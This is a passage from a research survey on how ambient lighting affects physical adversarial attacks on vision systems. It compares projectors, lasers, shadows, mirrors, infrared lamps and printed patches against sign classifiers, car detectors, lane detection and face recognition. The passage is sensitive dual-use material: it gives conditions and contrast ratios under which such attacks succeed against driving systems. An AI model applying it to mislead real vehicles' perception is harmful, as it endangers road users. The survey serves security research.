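Zhou, Yan and Liu (2024), in *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, projected patterns onto a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car, whose curved body is a less convenient surface than a flat traffic sign. They modelled how the body would distort the pattern and how the paint would change its colours. They filmed the car indoors at 100, 200 and 500 lux, from up to 20 degrees to either side, and counted the frames in which the detector did not report a car. The table gives averages at a distance of 1.5 metres.

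| Ambient light (lux) | YOLOv3, no attack | YOLOv3, attack | Mask R-CNN, no attack | Mask R-CNN, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 59% | 26% | 46% |
| 200 | 0% | 31% | 30% | 36% |
| 500 | 0% | 23% | 25% | 18% |

Mask R-CNN often missed the car even without the projection. At 200 lux it missed the plain car in 30% of frames and the attacked car in 36%, so the projection added only 6 percentage points. The 36% is higher than YOLOv3's 31%, but most of it is baseline error. At 500 lux Mask R-CNN missed the attacked car less often than the plain one. The projected light may have made the car easier to see, or the two sets of footage may have differed by chance.

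Zhou and colleagues also report success rates of up to 100%, reached against YOLOv3 at 100 lux with the camera almost directly behind the car. The attack was weaker from one side, where the camera captured less of the pattern. The 59% in the table is the average over all the angles, which is more relevant to a vehicle whose position the attacker does not control.

### When the pattern adapts to the light

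Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, found a much weaker effect of ambient light. Their system projects a pattern onto the object, photographs the result, checks the detector's score, adjusts the pattern and repeats. Because it does this on the real object rather than in a simulation, the pattern adapts to whatever light is present.

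One study ran a projected attack against YOLOv3 81 times, using a model car and testing each combination of three ambient light levels, three projectors, three distances and three angles once. The median drop in the detector's confidence was 12.67% at 100 lux, 10.56% at 200 lux and 8.86% at 400 lux. The differences between light levels were not statistically significant (p = 0.332). If light had no effect, differences at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time.

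The evidence is too weak to support Biton and colleagues' conclusion that their method is robust to varying light. The median drop shrinks steadily as the light gets brighter, by about 30% in total, and with only 27 runs at each light level, the effect of light is hard to separate from much larger effects. Increasing the distance from half a metre to 1.5 metres, for example, raised the median drop from 0.65% to 76.53%. Beyond 1.5 metres the detector could not find the car even without an attack, so the pattern seems to have worked best where detection was already difficult.

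The ambient light may also have been too dim to matter much. The weakest of the three projectors was rated at 1,800 lumens. If its image covered about one square metre, it would have put about 1,800 lux on the car, or 4.5 times the brightest ambient level. The stop-sign attacks still worked in more than 85% of frames at a similar ratio of projector light to ambient light. The flat result between 100 and 400 lux therefore doesn't rule out a steep drop in brighter surroundings.

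### Screens in sunlight

Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, directly compare attacks in a dim place and in full sun. They attached two flat screens to a car and displayed patterns that changed with the camera's position. They targeted YOLOv2, an earlier version of YOLOv3, and counted an attack as successful in a frame if the detector did not label the car as a car. They computed the patterns in three ways, each meant to suppress a different part of the detector's output.

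| What the pattern tried to suppress | Underground car park | Outdoors, sunny noon |
|---|---|---|
| The score for any object being present | 40% | 15% |
| The score for the label "car" | 41.3% | 21.6% |
| The product of the two scores | 80% | 23.2% |

Unlike the stop-sign researchers, Hoory and colleagues reused the same patterns in brighter light. They had randomly varied the patterns' brightness and contrast during optimisation, but this did not prepare them well enough for sunlight. They blame the overall brightness and especially sunlight reflecting off the screens into the camera. A screen sends its light straight to the camera, so the car's paint colour does not limit it as it would limit a projection. But the camera sets its exposure for a sunlit scene, which makes the screen look dim, and reflections then hide what is still visible of the pattern.

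Some of the errors counted as successes in the sun may have had nothing to do with the patterns, but the researchers give no error rate for the car at noon with blank screens. They also took no light readings. They compare the car park to a cloudy day, but an overcast sky gives at least 1,000 lux and an underground car park probably much less. The attack lost between about half and 70% of its success from the car park to full sun, but the experiment doesn't show at what light level it began to fail.

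### Projections onto faces

Face recognition gives an attacker more control, because the person the light is projected onto can stand still and face the camera. In *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Arora and colleagues, 2020), 25 volunteers tried to impersonate the same celebrity in a room with fixed lighting. Of these, 23 succeeded against the recognition model FaceNet, 21 against a similar model, SphereFace, and 15 against a commercial system that the researchers could not inspect. When ten volunteers tried to avoid being recognized, all ten succeeded against each of the two open models and seven succeeded against the commercial system.

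These rates are not comparable with the stop-sign results because each attempt lasted about 30 seconds and counted as a success if any captured image passed the system's matching threshold. A projection that worked in only a small share of frames could therefore have a 100% success rate.

Nguyen and colleagues list strong ambient or directional light among the reasons some attempts failed, along with extreme head poses, poor focus and projections that hid too much of the face for the system to detect it. They do not say how many failures each cause produced or how bright the light was. Their report therefore supports the claim that projected attacks fail more often in brighter surroundings, but it cannot be used to estimate how fast the failure rate rises.

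### Pulsed light and HDR cameras

Domeke and colleagues target high dynamic range (HDR) cameras with pulsed light. These cameras merge several exposures, and the flashes reach some more than others, so the exposures no longer match. In simulation, the attack had far more effect at night than by day.

The researchers also tested two real cameras at three measured light levels. The numbers below are median changes in pixel brightness, where positive values mean a brighter image.

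| Ambient light (lux) | iPhone 16 Pro | Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +60.44 | +5.98 |
| 27.3 | −6.12 | +1.00 |
| 239 | −4.51 | −0.12 |

Most of the effect had disappeared by 27 lux, which is still much darker than a lecture theatre. The median can hide brief failures, though. In a separate low-light test, half of the iPhone's frames were at least 80% darker than under a steady light of the same strength, even though the median frame was brighter.

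None of these results measure misclassification. In a test with a parked car and a driver-assistance system, the image region containing a traffic cone became at least 50% darker in 23% of frames, and the system's display stopped showing a planned path. Domeke and colleagues did not observe the software's internal decisions, and they say the test does not establish that object detection failed. Darkening may well cause a detector to miss an object, but the size of that effect at each light level has not been measured.

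### Tests on newer models

The lux-controlled experiments above tested YOLOv3 from 2018, Mask R-CNN from 2017, and two small sign classifiers from the same period. Because these models are old, the results are weak evidence about the light level at which a current detector would recover, though they are good evidence about how a projection loses contrast.

Biton and colleagues tested some of the patterns they made for YOLOv3 on YOLOv11, a more recent detector, at 100 lux. The patterns reduced YOLOv11's confidence to zero for a potted plant and a cup, and lowered it by 31.4% for a stop sign. The model car could not be used to measure the patterns' effect because YOLOv11 failed to detect it even without one. These results show that newer detectors can be vulnerable to projections in dim light, but not how quickly the vulnerability disappears as the light increases, because the tests used a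 single light level.

*VIPA* included two newer classifier designs, ViT and ConvNeXt v2, among its targets, but those tests varied the camera's position instead of the ambient light. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) notes that research on the lighting robustness of vision-language models, which process images and text together, has mostly used digital images rather than real scenes.

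*SwitchPatch* (2025) is an attack in which coloured light changes the effect of a printed patch. Its designers allowed for different intensities of coloured light when they computed the patch, but they still list sunlight intensity as a factor in the attack's success.

### The shape of the curve

The stop-sign results best fit an S-shaped curve, in which attack success stays near its maximum in dim light, drops steeply as the light increases, and then declines slowly. The models differ mainly in the light level at which the steep drop occurs. Drawing straight lines between the measured points gives a rough estimate of the light level at which each attack's success rate falls to 50%.

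| Model | Ambient light at 50% success (lux) | Light ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mask-RCNN | about 245 | 3.3 |
| Gtsrb-CNN | about 295 or 465, depending on the table | 2.7 or 1.7 |
| YOLOv3 | about 440 | 1.8 |
| Lisa-CNN | above 600 | below 1.3 |

Five light levels are too few to establish the exact shape of the curve, and no single model shows all of it. At 600 lux, the attack's success rate had only begun to fall against Lisa-CNN but had already reached the tail of the curve against Mask-RCNN. The model-car results of Zhou and colleagues have no flat top, probably because the attack was already failing from some angles at 100 lux.

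For projections onto objects, success rates above 600 lux are extrapolated. Optics and the complete failure that Man and colleagues recorded at noon, when they aimed a projector at the camera, are both good reasons to expect the attack's effect to approach zero in daylight. The measured success rate will level off at the baseline error instead of zero, so a study that doesn't also test unattacked footage can make an attack with no effect appear to work some of the time.

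### Why a lux threshold does not carry over

YOLOv3 appears in three of the experiments, and its results at similar light levels have almost nothing in common.

| Target | Ambient light (lux) | Result for YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Real stop sign, pattern across the whole face | 180 | Missed in 99.9% of frames |
| Model car, pattern on the rear | 200 | Missed in 31% of frames |
| Model car, small patch adjusted in place | 200 | Median confidence drop of 10.56% |

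Part of the difference comes from the measurements. A 10% drop in confidence may not hide an object, since a score that falls from 0.95 to 0.85 is still far above the usual thresholds. The last row also combines results for strong and weak projectors and for favourable and unfavourable distances.

The light ratio is a better basis for comparison than ambient light alone, but the results still disagree. Zhou and colleagues used a projector rated at 3,000 lumens. Even at about half that output, it would have put at least 700 lux on the car from two metres away, giving a light ratio above 3 at 200 lux of ambient light. The stop-sign attack on YOLOv3 still succeeded in 96.5% of frames at a lower ratio of 2.7. The remaining difference must come from other parts of the set-up, such as the curved surface, the smaller share of the object that the pattern covered, or the calibration. Zhou and colleagues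 describe calibrating once and then filming at the different light levels, so they may not have recomputed the pattern for each one.

A projector's rated output is unreliable. The stop-sign projector was rated at 4,000 lumens, but Lovisotto and colleagues measured about 2,200. The target surface also matters. Biton and colleagues projected patterns onto six cups that differed only in colour, all at 100 lux. Faster R-CNN, the detector, lost all confidence in the white, light grey and yellow cups. Its confidence fell by only 78% for the green cup, 46% for the orange one and 45% for the blue one, so a threshold measured on the white cup would be wrong for the blue one.

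Lovisotto and colleagues suggest that their attack is practical below about 400 lux, for example on a dark overcast day or close to sunset. Zhou and colleagues repeat this limit for their projections onto vehicles. In their own tests, however, the attack's success rate against YOLOv3 had already fallen to 31% at 200 lux, and the attack on Mask R-CNN had almost no effect beyond the baseline error.

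## Which light-based attacks work in daylight?

The attacks best suited to daylight use the sun itself, either by casting a shadow on the object or by reflecting sunlight onto it. A laser can also remain visible in daylight because it concentrates its power on a small spot. A near-infrared lamp, whose light some cameras record but people cannot see, becomes less effective as the surroundings get brighter, as does a projector. Outdoor evidence is thin for all four. Researchers have tested shadows, reflections and laser spots on objects "in the daytime" without giving light readings. The infrared researchers measured the light, but they worked at about 1,000 lux, the dim end of an overcast day.

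### How each attack depends on ambient light

*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* separates attacks that bring their own light source, such as projectors and lasers, from those that exploit ambient light, such as shadows and reflections. The difference is easiest to see if we split the ambient illuminance into direct sunlight, D, and everything else, S, which is mostly light from the sky. Each attack makes one part of the target surface brighter than another, by the following factors:

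- A source of fixed power that adds L lux gives 1 + L/(D + S).
- A shadow that blocks all the direct sunlight gives 1 + D/S.
- A mirror that sends a fraction m of the direct sunlight onto the object gives 1 + mD/(D + S) if the sun also shines on the object, and 1 + mD/S if the object is in the shade.

If direct sunlight (D) and skylight (S) both double, the fixed source's relative contribution halves, while the shadow and the reflection keep the same contrast. Their effect in lux grows as the sunlight gets brighter, but auto-exposure cancels that growth in the image. Their contrast therefore depends on what share of the light comes directly from the sun. When a cloud covers the sun, D falls towards zero and both attacks disappear, even if the sky is still bright.

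The Paris medians show roughly how large these effects are. An upright sensor received 47,700 lux when facing the sun and 10,700 lux when facing away, so D is about 37,000 lux. A shadow on the sunny side would make the lit part about 4.5 times as bright as the shaded part, the same contrast the stop-sign projector could produce at about 230 lux. A perfect mirror would also make an object in the shade 4.5 times as bright, but one already in the sun only 1.8 times as bright.

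Bright surroundings overwhelm a shadow cast by a lamp but not one cast by the sun, although *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) groups shadows with projectors and lasers as attacks that bright surroundings overwhelm.

Two attacks that use lamps worked less well in bright ambient light, as expected. When lit by a coloured torch, the printed patch in *SwitchPatch* almost never worked in strong light at about 2 p.m. and worked best at about 5 p.m. It worked less well at about 8 p.m. because the camera also needs enough light to capture the patch. In *FIGhost* (2025), the attacker secretly trains a model to react to fluorescent ink that glows under an ultraviolet lamp. The attack's success also fell as ambient light increased, though by only 9.62 percentage points for one vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5.

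### Shadows and the coefficient k

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, attacked traffic-sign classifiers with a single triangular shadow. To simulate it, they converted each image to a colour format that stores lightness separately from colour, and multiplied the lightness inside the triangle by a coefficient, k. A k of 1 adds no shadow, and lower values make the shadow darker. In 400 photographs of real shadows, the average k was 0.43, while the two colour channels changed much less.

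k is a ratio of lightness as people perceive it, so it is not the same as a ratio of lux. Perceived lightness rises roughly with the cube root of the light, and a shadow with a k of 0.43 receives far less than 43% of the light around it. The second column below converts k into a share of light, assuming that the lit surface appears at half the image's maximum brightness. The other columns give the untargeted success rates that Zhong and colleagues found in simulation.

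| k | Light left in the shadow (approximate) | Lisa-CNN | Gtsrb-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4% | 100.00% | 97.37% |
| 0.30 | 7% | 99.73% | 95.14% |
| 0.43 | 15% | 98.23% | 90.47% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 96.04% | 87.15% |
| 0.60 | 30% | 88.81% | 80.36% |
| 0.70 | 43% | 72.71% | 66.73% |

As the shadow gets fainter, the attack succeeds less often and the search for a working triangle takes longer. For Lisa-CNN, the search needed an average of 91 queries to the classifier at a k of 0.43 and 293 at 0.70. The success rates probably overstate how well the attack works, because the search chose a new triangle for every image and every value of k. They show how often some triangle works at a given darkness, which is a much easier test than keeping one triangle in place while the light changes. The researchers also left out images in which the sign was already dark or in shadow.

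The conversion helps explain why the attack fails under several light sources. If two equal lamps light a sign and the attacker blocks one, the shaded area receives half the light, which corresponds to a k of about 0.75, beyond the range in the table. An overcast sky acts like a great many weak lamps, and a piece of cardboard blocks only a few of them. In the Paris example, by contrast, the shaded area keeps about 22% of the light, for a k of about 0.52.

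Zhong and colleagues also say that the attack needs a strong light source and that poor lighting raises k. "Strong" must mean strong relative to the other light, because a torch, though surely much weaker than the sun, cast effective shadows in their indoor test. They ran that test in a dark stairwell on four speed limit signs, and the classifier misread 95% to 100% of the frames in each of the four videos.

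The outdoor test used one US 25 mph speed limit sign and one 220-frame video shot while approaching it. The classifier misread the sign in every frame, labeling it a 35 mph limit in 211 of them. This is good evidence that a shadow cast in sunlight can work from a range of distances. We can't infer much about how often one would work, because the test covered only one sign, one shadow and one occasion. The researchers describe the conditions as daytime with sunlight but report neither the illuminance nor the value of k for that shadow. They also don't report footage of the sign without the shadow, though the classifier's error rate on ordinary test images was below 1%.

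The sun's movement also limits how long a shadow attack works. In a simulation of eight German speed limit signs, a fixed obstacle caused errors for dozens of seconds to several minutes before its shadow moved too far. On one sign, the errors lasted 2 minutes and 45 seconds. A shadow attack therefore depends on the time of day as well as the weather.

### Sunlit stripes on a road

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes an attack that depends on sunlight. The light passes through openings in an obstacle and forms bright stripes inside a larger shadow. Driver-assistance software can mistake these stripes for lane markings. The attack targets lane detection rather than object recognition, but the study is relevant here because the researchers measured the illuminance of the stripes.

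Researchers moved a driver-assistance device along a model road 1.65 metres long and recorded how far it travelled before the software first mistook a stripe for a lane boundary. Brighter stripes fooled the software sooner, after 10.2 centimetres at about 757 lux compared with 63.5 centimetres at about 40 lux.

This confirms that stronger contrast helps the attack, but not that more daylight does. The stripes came from a lamp, and the researchers don't report the illuminance of the shadow around them. If the room light stayed the same, brightening the lamp raised the light ratio, and a higher ratio would help a projector just as much. Outdoors, when the sun gets brighter, the skylight inside the shadow usually does too.

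The attack succeeded in a full-size test in real sunlight, at 10 a.m. on a closed course. The car followed the stripes out of its lane and hit a cardboard barrier. The researchers give no light reading for that test.

### Reflected sunlight

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RFLA*, used a mirror to cast a coloured shape onto the target. They argue that this solves the problem earlier light-based attacks had in daylight, because the sun is the light source.

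Their physical test used six printed photographs. For each one, they computed a rectangle of light to fool ResNet-50, then reflected it onto the print in each of eight colours and photographed the result from two metres away. This gave 48 photographs using sunlight and 48 using a torch. The attack succeeded in 39 of the sunlit photographs (81.25%) and 42 of the torchlit ones (87.5%). The rates were the same for two other classifiers, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121.

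Wang and colleagues take the identical rates as a sign that the attack transfers well between models. A few of the six pictures may instead have been easy to misread under almost any bright shape. A separate simulation with white triangles lends some support to this second explanation. Random search found a triangle that fooled the model for 81.5% of images, averaged over six classifiers, compared with 95.1% for the researchers' search method. The physical test included no photographs of the prints without the reflected light, so the baseline error is unknown.

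The researchers didn't report illuminance, although it matters a great deal for this attack whether the target was in the sun or in the shade. By the estimate above, even a perfect mirror would add less light than a sunlit print already receives, and a coloured filter would block some of the reflected light. "Sunlight" in the results refers to the source of the reflected light, not to the brightness of the ambient light on the print.

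In simulations on 1,000 varied images, the attack succeeded more than 97% of the time with every shape except a thin line, though triangles fooled Lisa-CNN on only 68.5% of stop-sign images. These rates poorly predict how well the attack would work with sunlight, because the simulation blends a colour into the image, which can darken pixels, whereas reflected light can only brighten them. Wang and colleagues reduced this mismatch in the physical test by using colours measured from real reflections. They also expect the attack to fail in fog and rain.

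### Laser spots

A laser has a fixed power, so its contrast falls as ambient light rises, but the contrast starts much higher because the beam is concentrated on a small spot. Three lumens spread over a stop sign 60 centimetres across add only about 10 lux, while the same light on one square centimetre adds 30,000 lux, which is comparable to direct sunlight on an upright sign. However, the attacker can brighten only a few small spots and has little choice of colour.

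For *Adversarial Laser Spot* (2022), Hu, Wang and colleagues put ten green spots on a stop sign outdoors and took 108 photographs from three angles. The published percentages are consistent with 36 photographs from each angle.

| Viewing angle | Photographs misclassified | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 29 of 36 | 80.56% |
| 30° | 28 of 36 | 77.78% |
| 45° | 15 of 36 | 41.67% |

These rates are surprisingly high, given that in the researchers' simulations on 1,000 varied images, 15 spots fooled the same classifier, ResNet-50, only about half the time. The background may explain the difference. ResNet-50 mostly labeled the attacked stop sign a "park bench" or a "lawn mower", which seem to fit a grassy scene better than green dots on a sign. Hu and colleagues report no photographs of the same sign without the laser, which would have shown whether the scene itself was causing errors.

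They describe their method as the first light-based physical attack to work in the daytime, but the shadow attack by Zhong and colleagues, which they cite, had already worked in sunlight. They also report no light measurements, and a "daytime" photograph could have been taken at 1,000 lux or at 90,000. Concentrated light could plausibly compete with sunlight, but this experiment does not establish how much sunlight the attack can withstand.

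### Why some cameras record near-infrared light

Humans can see light with wavelengths up to about 760 nanometres, but the silicon sensors in ordinary cameras respond up to about 1,000 nanometres. Most consumer cameras have a filter that removes infrared light so that colours look natural. Without the filter, infrared light reaches the same pixels as visible light and usually appears red, purple or magenta.

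*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, NDSS, February 2026) reports that many vehicle cameras have no infrared-blocking filter. Filters add cost and reduce sensitivity at night, and infrared light helps cameras detect lane markings. The researchers tested two camera modules without filters but no production vehicle, so the number of exposed cars remains uncertain. A camera with an effective filter would not record the attack.

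An unfiltered colour camera adds infrared and visible light together, so a bright visible scene drowns out the attacker's infrared. In a camera that blocked visible light, the attacker's infrared would compete only with ambient infrared. Sunlight also contains a lot of infrared, which lux readings miss because lux measures only visible light. An infrared lamp likewise adds 0 lux to a sign, so the light ratio as defined for visible light cannot describe the attack.

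### How the infrared effect fades in each colour channel

The lamp in this attack lights the whole sign except for a pattern of small squares, which keep their normal colour while everything around them shifts. Zimmer and colleagues model the shift as

IR_c = VIS_c + ρ_c × VIS_r

Here c is one of the three colour channels, VIS_c is its value under ambient light alone, and IR_c is its value with the infrared lamp on. VIS_r is the red channel's value under ambient light. The factor ρ_c gives the size of the infrared contribution, so if ρ_r is 0.5, the lamp raises the red value by 50%.

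To estimate ρ, the researchers photographed signs with and without the lamp at 100 to 6,000 lux and fitted a curve for each colour channel. The effect is largest in red, but it shrinks in all three channels as the ambient light increases, because the lamp's power is fixed. The squares stop standing out as the rest of the sign returns to its normal colour.

They then used the model to simulate attacks at six light levels, computing a new pattern for each image.

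| Ambient light (lux) | Speed limit read as the lowest limit | Stop sign read as a speed limit | Any wrong label | YOLOv8 misses the sign | Faster R-CNN misses the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96.1% | 76.4% | 95.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 95.6% | 73.4% | 94.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 92.5% | 69.2% | 93.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 3,000 | 81.4% | 57.2% | 89.0% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| 4,000 | 41.1% | 15.1% | 67.9% | 95.4% | 91.9% |
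| 5,000 | 4.7% | 1.3% | 28.6% | 84.5% | 56.3% |

The first three columns of results are for a small classifier trained on German signs. Attack success rates against it stay nearly flat up to 2,000 lux and then drop sharply, as the stop-sign projector's do at much lower light levels. Targeted attacks fail earlier than untargeted ones because they need a larger change to the image. Success rates fall more slowly against the detectors, though an attack is easier when the pattern is tailored to a single image.

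### Infrared tests on real signs

The researchers ran all the stationary physical tests, first in a basement and then in a car park, at an average of about 1,000 lux measured on the sign's surface. They tried ten patterns for each task. They also filmed from a car that started 30 metres away and drove past the sign, and calculated the share of frames in which the attack succeeded.

| Task | Indoors | Outdoors | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
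|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a lower one | 100% | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit read as a higher one | 100% | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong label | 100% | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Detector misses the sign | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

The car's speed had little consistent effect. The untargeted attack did worse from the moving car than the targeted ones, even though its goal is easier, so differences between the signs, patterns and drives probably matter as much as the goal. The driving tests lasted several hours, and the paper gives no separate light readings for them.

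Distance mattered mainly in combination with the viewing angle. Indoors, with the camera 2 metres to the side of the sign, every pattern for raising the speed limit worked at every distance from 4 to 9 metres. With the camera 1.5 metres to the side, the success rate fell to between 60% and 70% at distances of 7 to 9 metres, where the lamp's reflection was more prominent. With the camera 2.5 metres to the side, it was 50% at a distance of 5 metres. Car headlights had no significant effect, as expected, because regulations limit them to about 22 lux at a sign's height from 9 metres away.

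This is the best-measured evidence for any attack in this group, but it covers only the dimmest daylight. The attack worked up to 300 lux with a weaker lamp and up to 1,100 lux with a stronger one. Keeping the same contrast at the median light level in Paris, on a surface facing the sun, would take about 43 times the stronger lamp's power, even before counting the sun's own infrared. The successes at 2,000 lux and above were only simulated.

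### When short exposures defeat an infrared display

*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) describes an infrared attack that fails in bright light for a different reason. The attack uses a spinning row of infrared lights, which a camera records as a solid shape if its exposure lasts for at least one full turn. In bright surroundings, auto-exposure shortens the exposure and the camera records only part of the shape. At 600 lux, the stop-sign camera's exposure is 9 milliseconds, so the row would have to spin 111 times per second. At 18,000 lux, the same camera would need an exposure of about 0.3 milliseconds, and the row would have to spin more than 3,000 times per second.

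Kühr and colleagues compared daytime tests indoors with tests at night, but did not test in bright daylight. At short range, the attack usually worked better at night. From five metres, a full circle of light from a spinning display made the classifier ConvNeXt misread a 30 km/h sign in 4% of frames by day and 88% at night. In the baseline test, with the display spinning but its lights off, the classifiers read almost every frame correctly.

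However, darkness sometimes made attacks less effective. A shape made of two separate segments fooled ConvNeXt on a stop sign in 97% of daytime frames at 15 metres but in 0.2% at night, when the camera's exposure changed and blurred the segments.

### How the attacks compare

| Attack | Effect of more ambient light | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Visible projector | Weakens it | Strong up to 600 lux, with five measured light levels |
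| Coloured torch on a printed patch | Weakens it by day, though the patch needs some light | Weak, with three times of day |
| Near-infrared lamp | Weakens it | Moderate, with physical tests near 1,000 lux and simulations up to 5,000 lux |
| Spinning infrared display | Defeats it once exposures become too short | Moderate for the timing limit, with no test in bright daylight |
| Laser spots | Weakens them, from a high starting level | Weak, with 108 photographs of a stop sign and no light readings |
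| Shadow on an object | Direct sun strengthens it; diffuse light weakens it | Moderate in simulation, weak outdoors, with one video and no light readings |
| Reflected sunlight | Direct sun strengthens it, most of all on a shaded object | Weak, with 48 sunlit photographs and no light readings |
| Sunlit stripes on a road | Direct sun strengthens them; diffuse light weakens them | Moderate for contrast on a model road, weak outdoors, and for lanes only |

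## How does lighting affect perturbations printed or painted on the object?

A printed pattern brightens and dims with the object around it, so in principle it should work equally well at noon and at dusk, but experiments only partly support this. In one set of virtual scenes, printed camouflage stayed effective from the darkest light level to the brightest. In a laboratory test, however, a printed patch stopped working once the camera overexposed it. Two other designs need a lamp to activate the printed pattern.

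### Why the contrast of a printed pattern survives

Without a projector, the recorded brightness of a surface is p = k × t × ρ × A, where k is gain, t is exposure time, ρ is reflectance and A is ambient illuminance. Take two neighbouring inks with reflectances ρ₁ and ρ₂. Dividing one brightness by the other gives

(k × t × ρ₁ × A) / (k × t × ρ₂ × A) = ρ₁/ρ₂

Ambient light cancels out of the brightness ratio between two printed inks, whereas for a projection the ratio was 1 + L/A. An ink that reflects 60% of the light is four times as bright as one that reflects 15%, whether the surface receives 100 lux or 50,000. If auto-exposure also keeps the overall brightness of the image steady, the camera records nearly the same picture in both cases.

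The argument holds only if the camera can adjust its exposure. The table shows the two inks at a fixed exposure that gives the paler ink a pixel value of 200 in normal light.

| Light compared with normal | 60% ink | 15% ink | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 57 | 30 | 27 |
| 1/4 | 107 | 57 | 50 |
| Normal | 200 | 107 | 93 |
| 4 times | 255 (saturated) | 200 | 55 |
| 16 times | 255 (saturated) | 255 (saturated) | 0 |

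Too much light harms the pattern more than too little. At one sixteenth of the normal light, the two inks still differ by 27 levels in the image, though sensor noise will obscure some of that difference. At 16 times the normal light, both inks appear pure white, so the pattern disappears. Auto-exposure prevents most of this, but a camera that sets its exposure for a dark street can still overexpose a sign in a patch of sun.

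### Shadows, glare and coloured light

The ambient light cancels only if both inks receive the same light. A shadow across half of the pattern breaks that condition. In the Paris example, a shaded surface received about 22% as much light as one in the sun. In that shade, the 60% ink would reflect about 13% as much light as a perfectly white surface in the sun, slightly less than the 15% ink would in full sun. The shaded pale part of the design would look darker than the sunlit dark part, with a new edge where the shadow ends.

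A glossy print reflects some light like a mirror, before the light passes through the ink. This glare adds the same amount of light to every colour, which reduces the contrast between them. If the glare equals 30% of the illuminance, the two inks return 90% and 45% instead of 60% and 15%, and their ratio falls from 4 to 2. Daylight reduces the contrast of a projection in much the same way. Glare depends on the angles between the light, the print and the camera, so it can appear and disappear as a vehicle approaches.

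Coloured light changes a camera's red, green and blue readings by different amounts. Red ink and white paper both reflect red light well, so they look almost identical under a pure red lamp. White balance can undo a mild tint, such as that of evening daylight, but it can't recover the difference between two inks if the lamp emits none of the wavelengths that they reflect differently.

### Colours lost between the design and the photograph

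Printing itself also weakens a pattern, even before the lighting changes. Biton and colleagues, whose projection tests appear above, first measured this effect on ordinary patches. They computed patches for five objects against two detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, then compared a patch pasted into the image with the same patch printed on a professional press.

| Detector | Mean confidence, no patch | Patch added digitally | Patch printed |
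|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Printing removed more than three quarters of the effect. Biton and colleagues attribute this loss to the printed colours and the noise in real images, and they report that 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital patches and photographs of the prints. However, 78.26% of pixels also differed between photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart, so the largest difference at any single pixel is more informative. It averaged 221 levels out of 255 for the prints and 75 for the unchanged scene, although slight misalignment at a sharp edge could also produce a large value.

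Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, describe the colour loss more directly. They photographed a printed patch in normal daylight, and the photograph had less saturated colours and softer edges than the original file. They used ordinary paper and a standard printer, so some of the loss may be specific to that print.

Attackers can account for some of these effects when they design the pattern. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) describes two penalties that designers commonly add to the optimisation. The non-printability score steers the pattern towards colours that a printer can reproduce, and total variation discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which printers and cameras handle poorly. EOT can also include random changes in brightness and contrast. These methods keep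 the attack from relying on colours that the printer cannot make, but they cannot restore those colours.

### A printed patch with the exposure fixed

Schack and colleagues tested printed patches on a table-top scene with a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. They varied the light from 4 to 61 lux, all far dimmer than an office, and fixed the exposure time so that the image would be overexposed at the bright end. The experiment therefore mainly tests the effect of bad exposure. With auto-exposure on, the same change in light might have made little difference.

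The main tests ran the YOLOv3 detector on scenes with a "global" patch, which an attacker can place anywhere to suppress the detection of everything near it. The score was mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a detector finds the right objects with few false alarms, so a low score means the patch is working. Dimming the light made little difference to the printed patch. But once the image began to saturate, the patch stopped working, and the detector scored as well as it did with no patch. The two-ink table predicts this asymmetry between dimming and saturation.

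When the researchers instead inserted the patch into an image and changed the brightness in software, the patch worked equally well over the whole range. Someone who had tested only in software would have concluded that brightness doesn't matter.

To match the two experiments, Schack and colleagues converted their range of 4 to 61 lux into 68 to 243 lux "as measured in the images". The converted figures are probably closer to pixel values than to illuminance, because gamma correction alone would turn the 15-fold increase in light into a roughly 3.5-fold increase, close to the ratio of 243 to 68. Citing this study as evidence about patches at 243 lux would be a mistake.

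A second, "local" patch, which must overlap the object it hides, gave nearly the opposite result. The table shows the YOLOv5 detector's confidence in four of the objects.

| Light (lux) | Person | Plant | Bottle | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch, normal light | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.37 | not available |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 15 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.38 |
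| 35 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 61 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.71 |

Brighter light helped the patch hide the person and the bottle, made little difference for the plant until the brightest settings, and made the patch less effective on the racket. Schack and colleagues suggest that this patch suffered less from saturation because no bright spots of light fell on it, and they call for further tests. The results may also reflect how hard the objects were to recognise without the patch. The paper reports confidence without the patch only for normal light, and an overexposed person or a thin racket in near darkness may have been hard to recognise anyway.

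### The same patch under a coloured lamp

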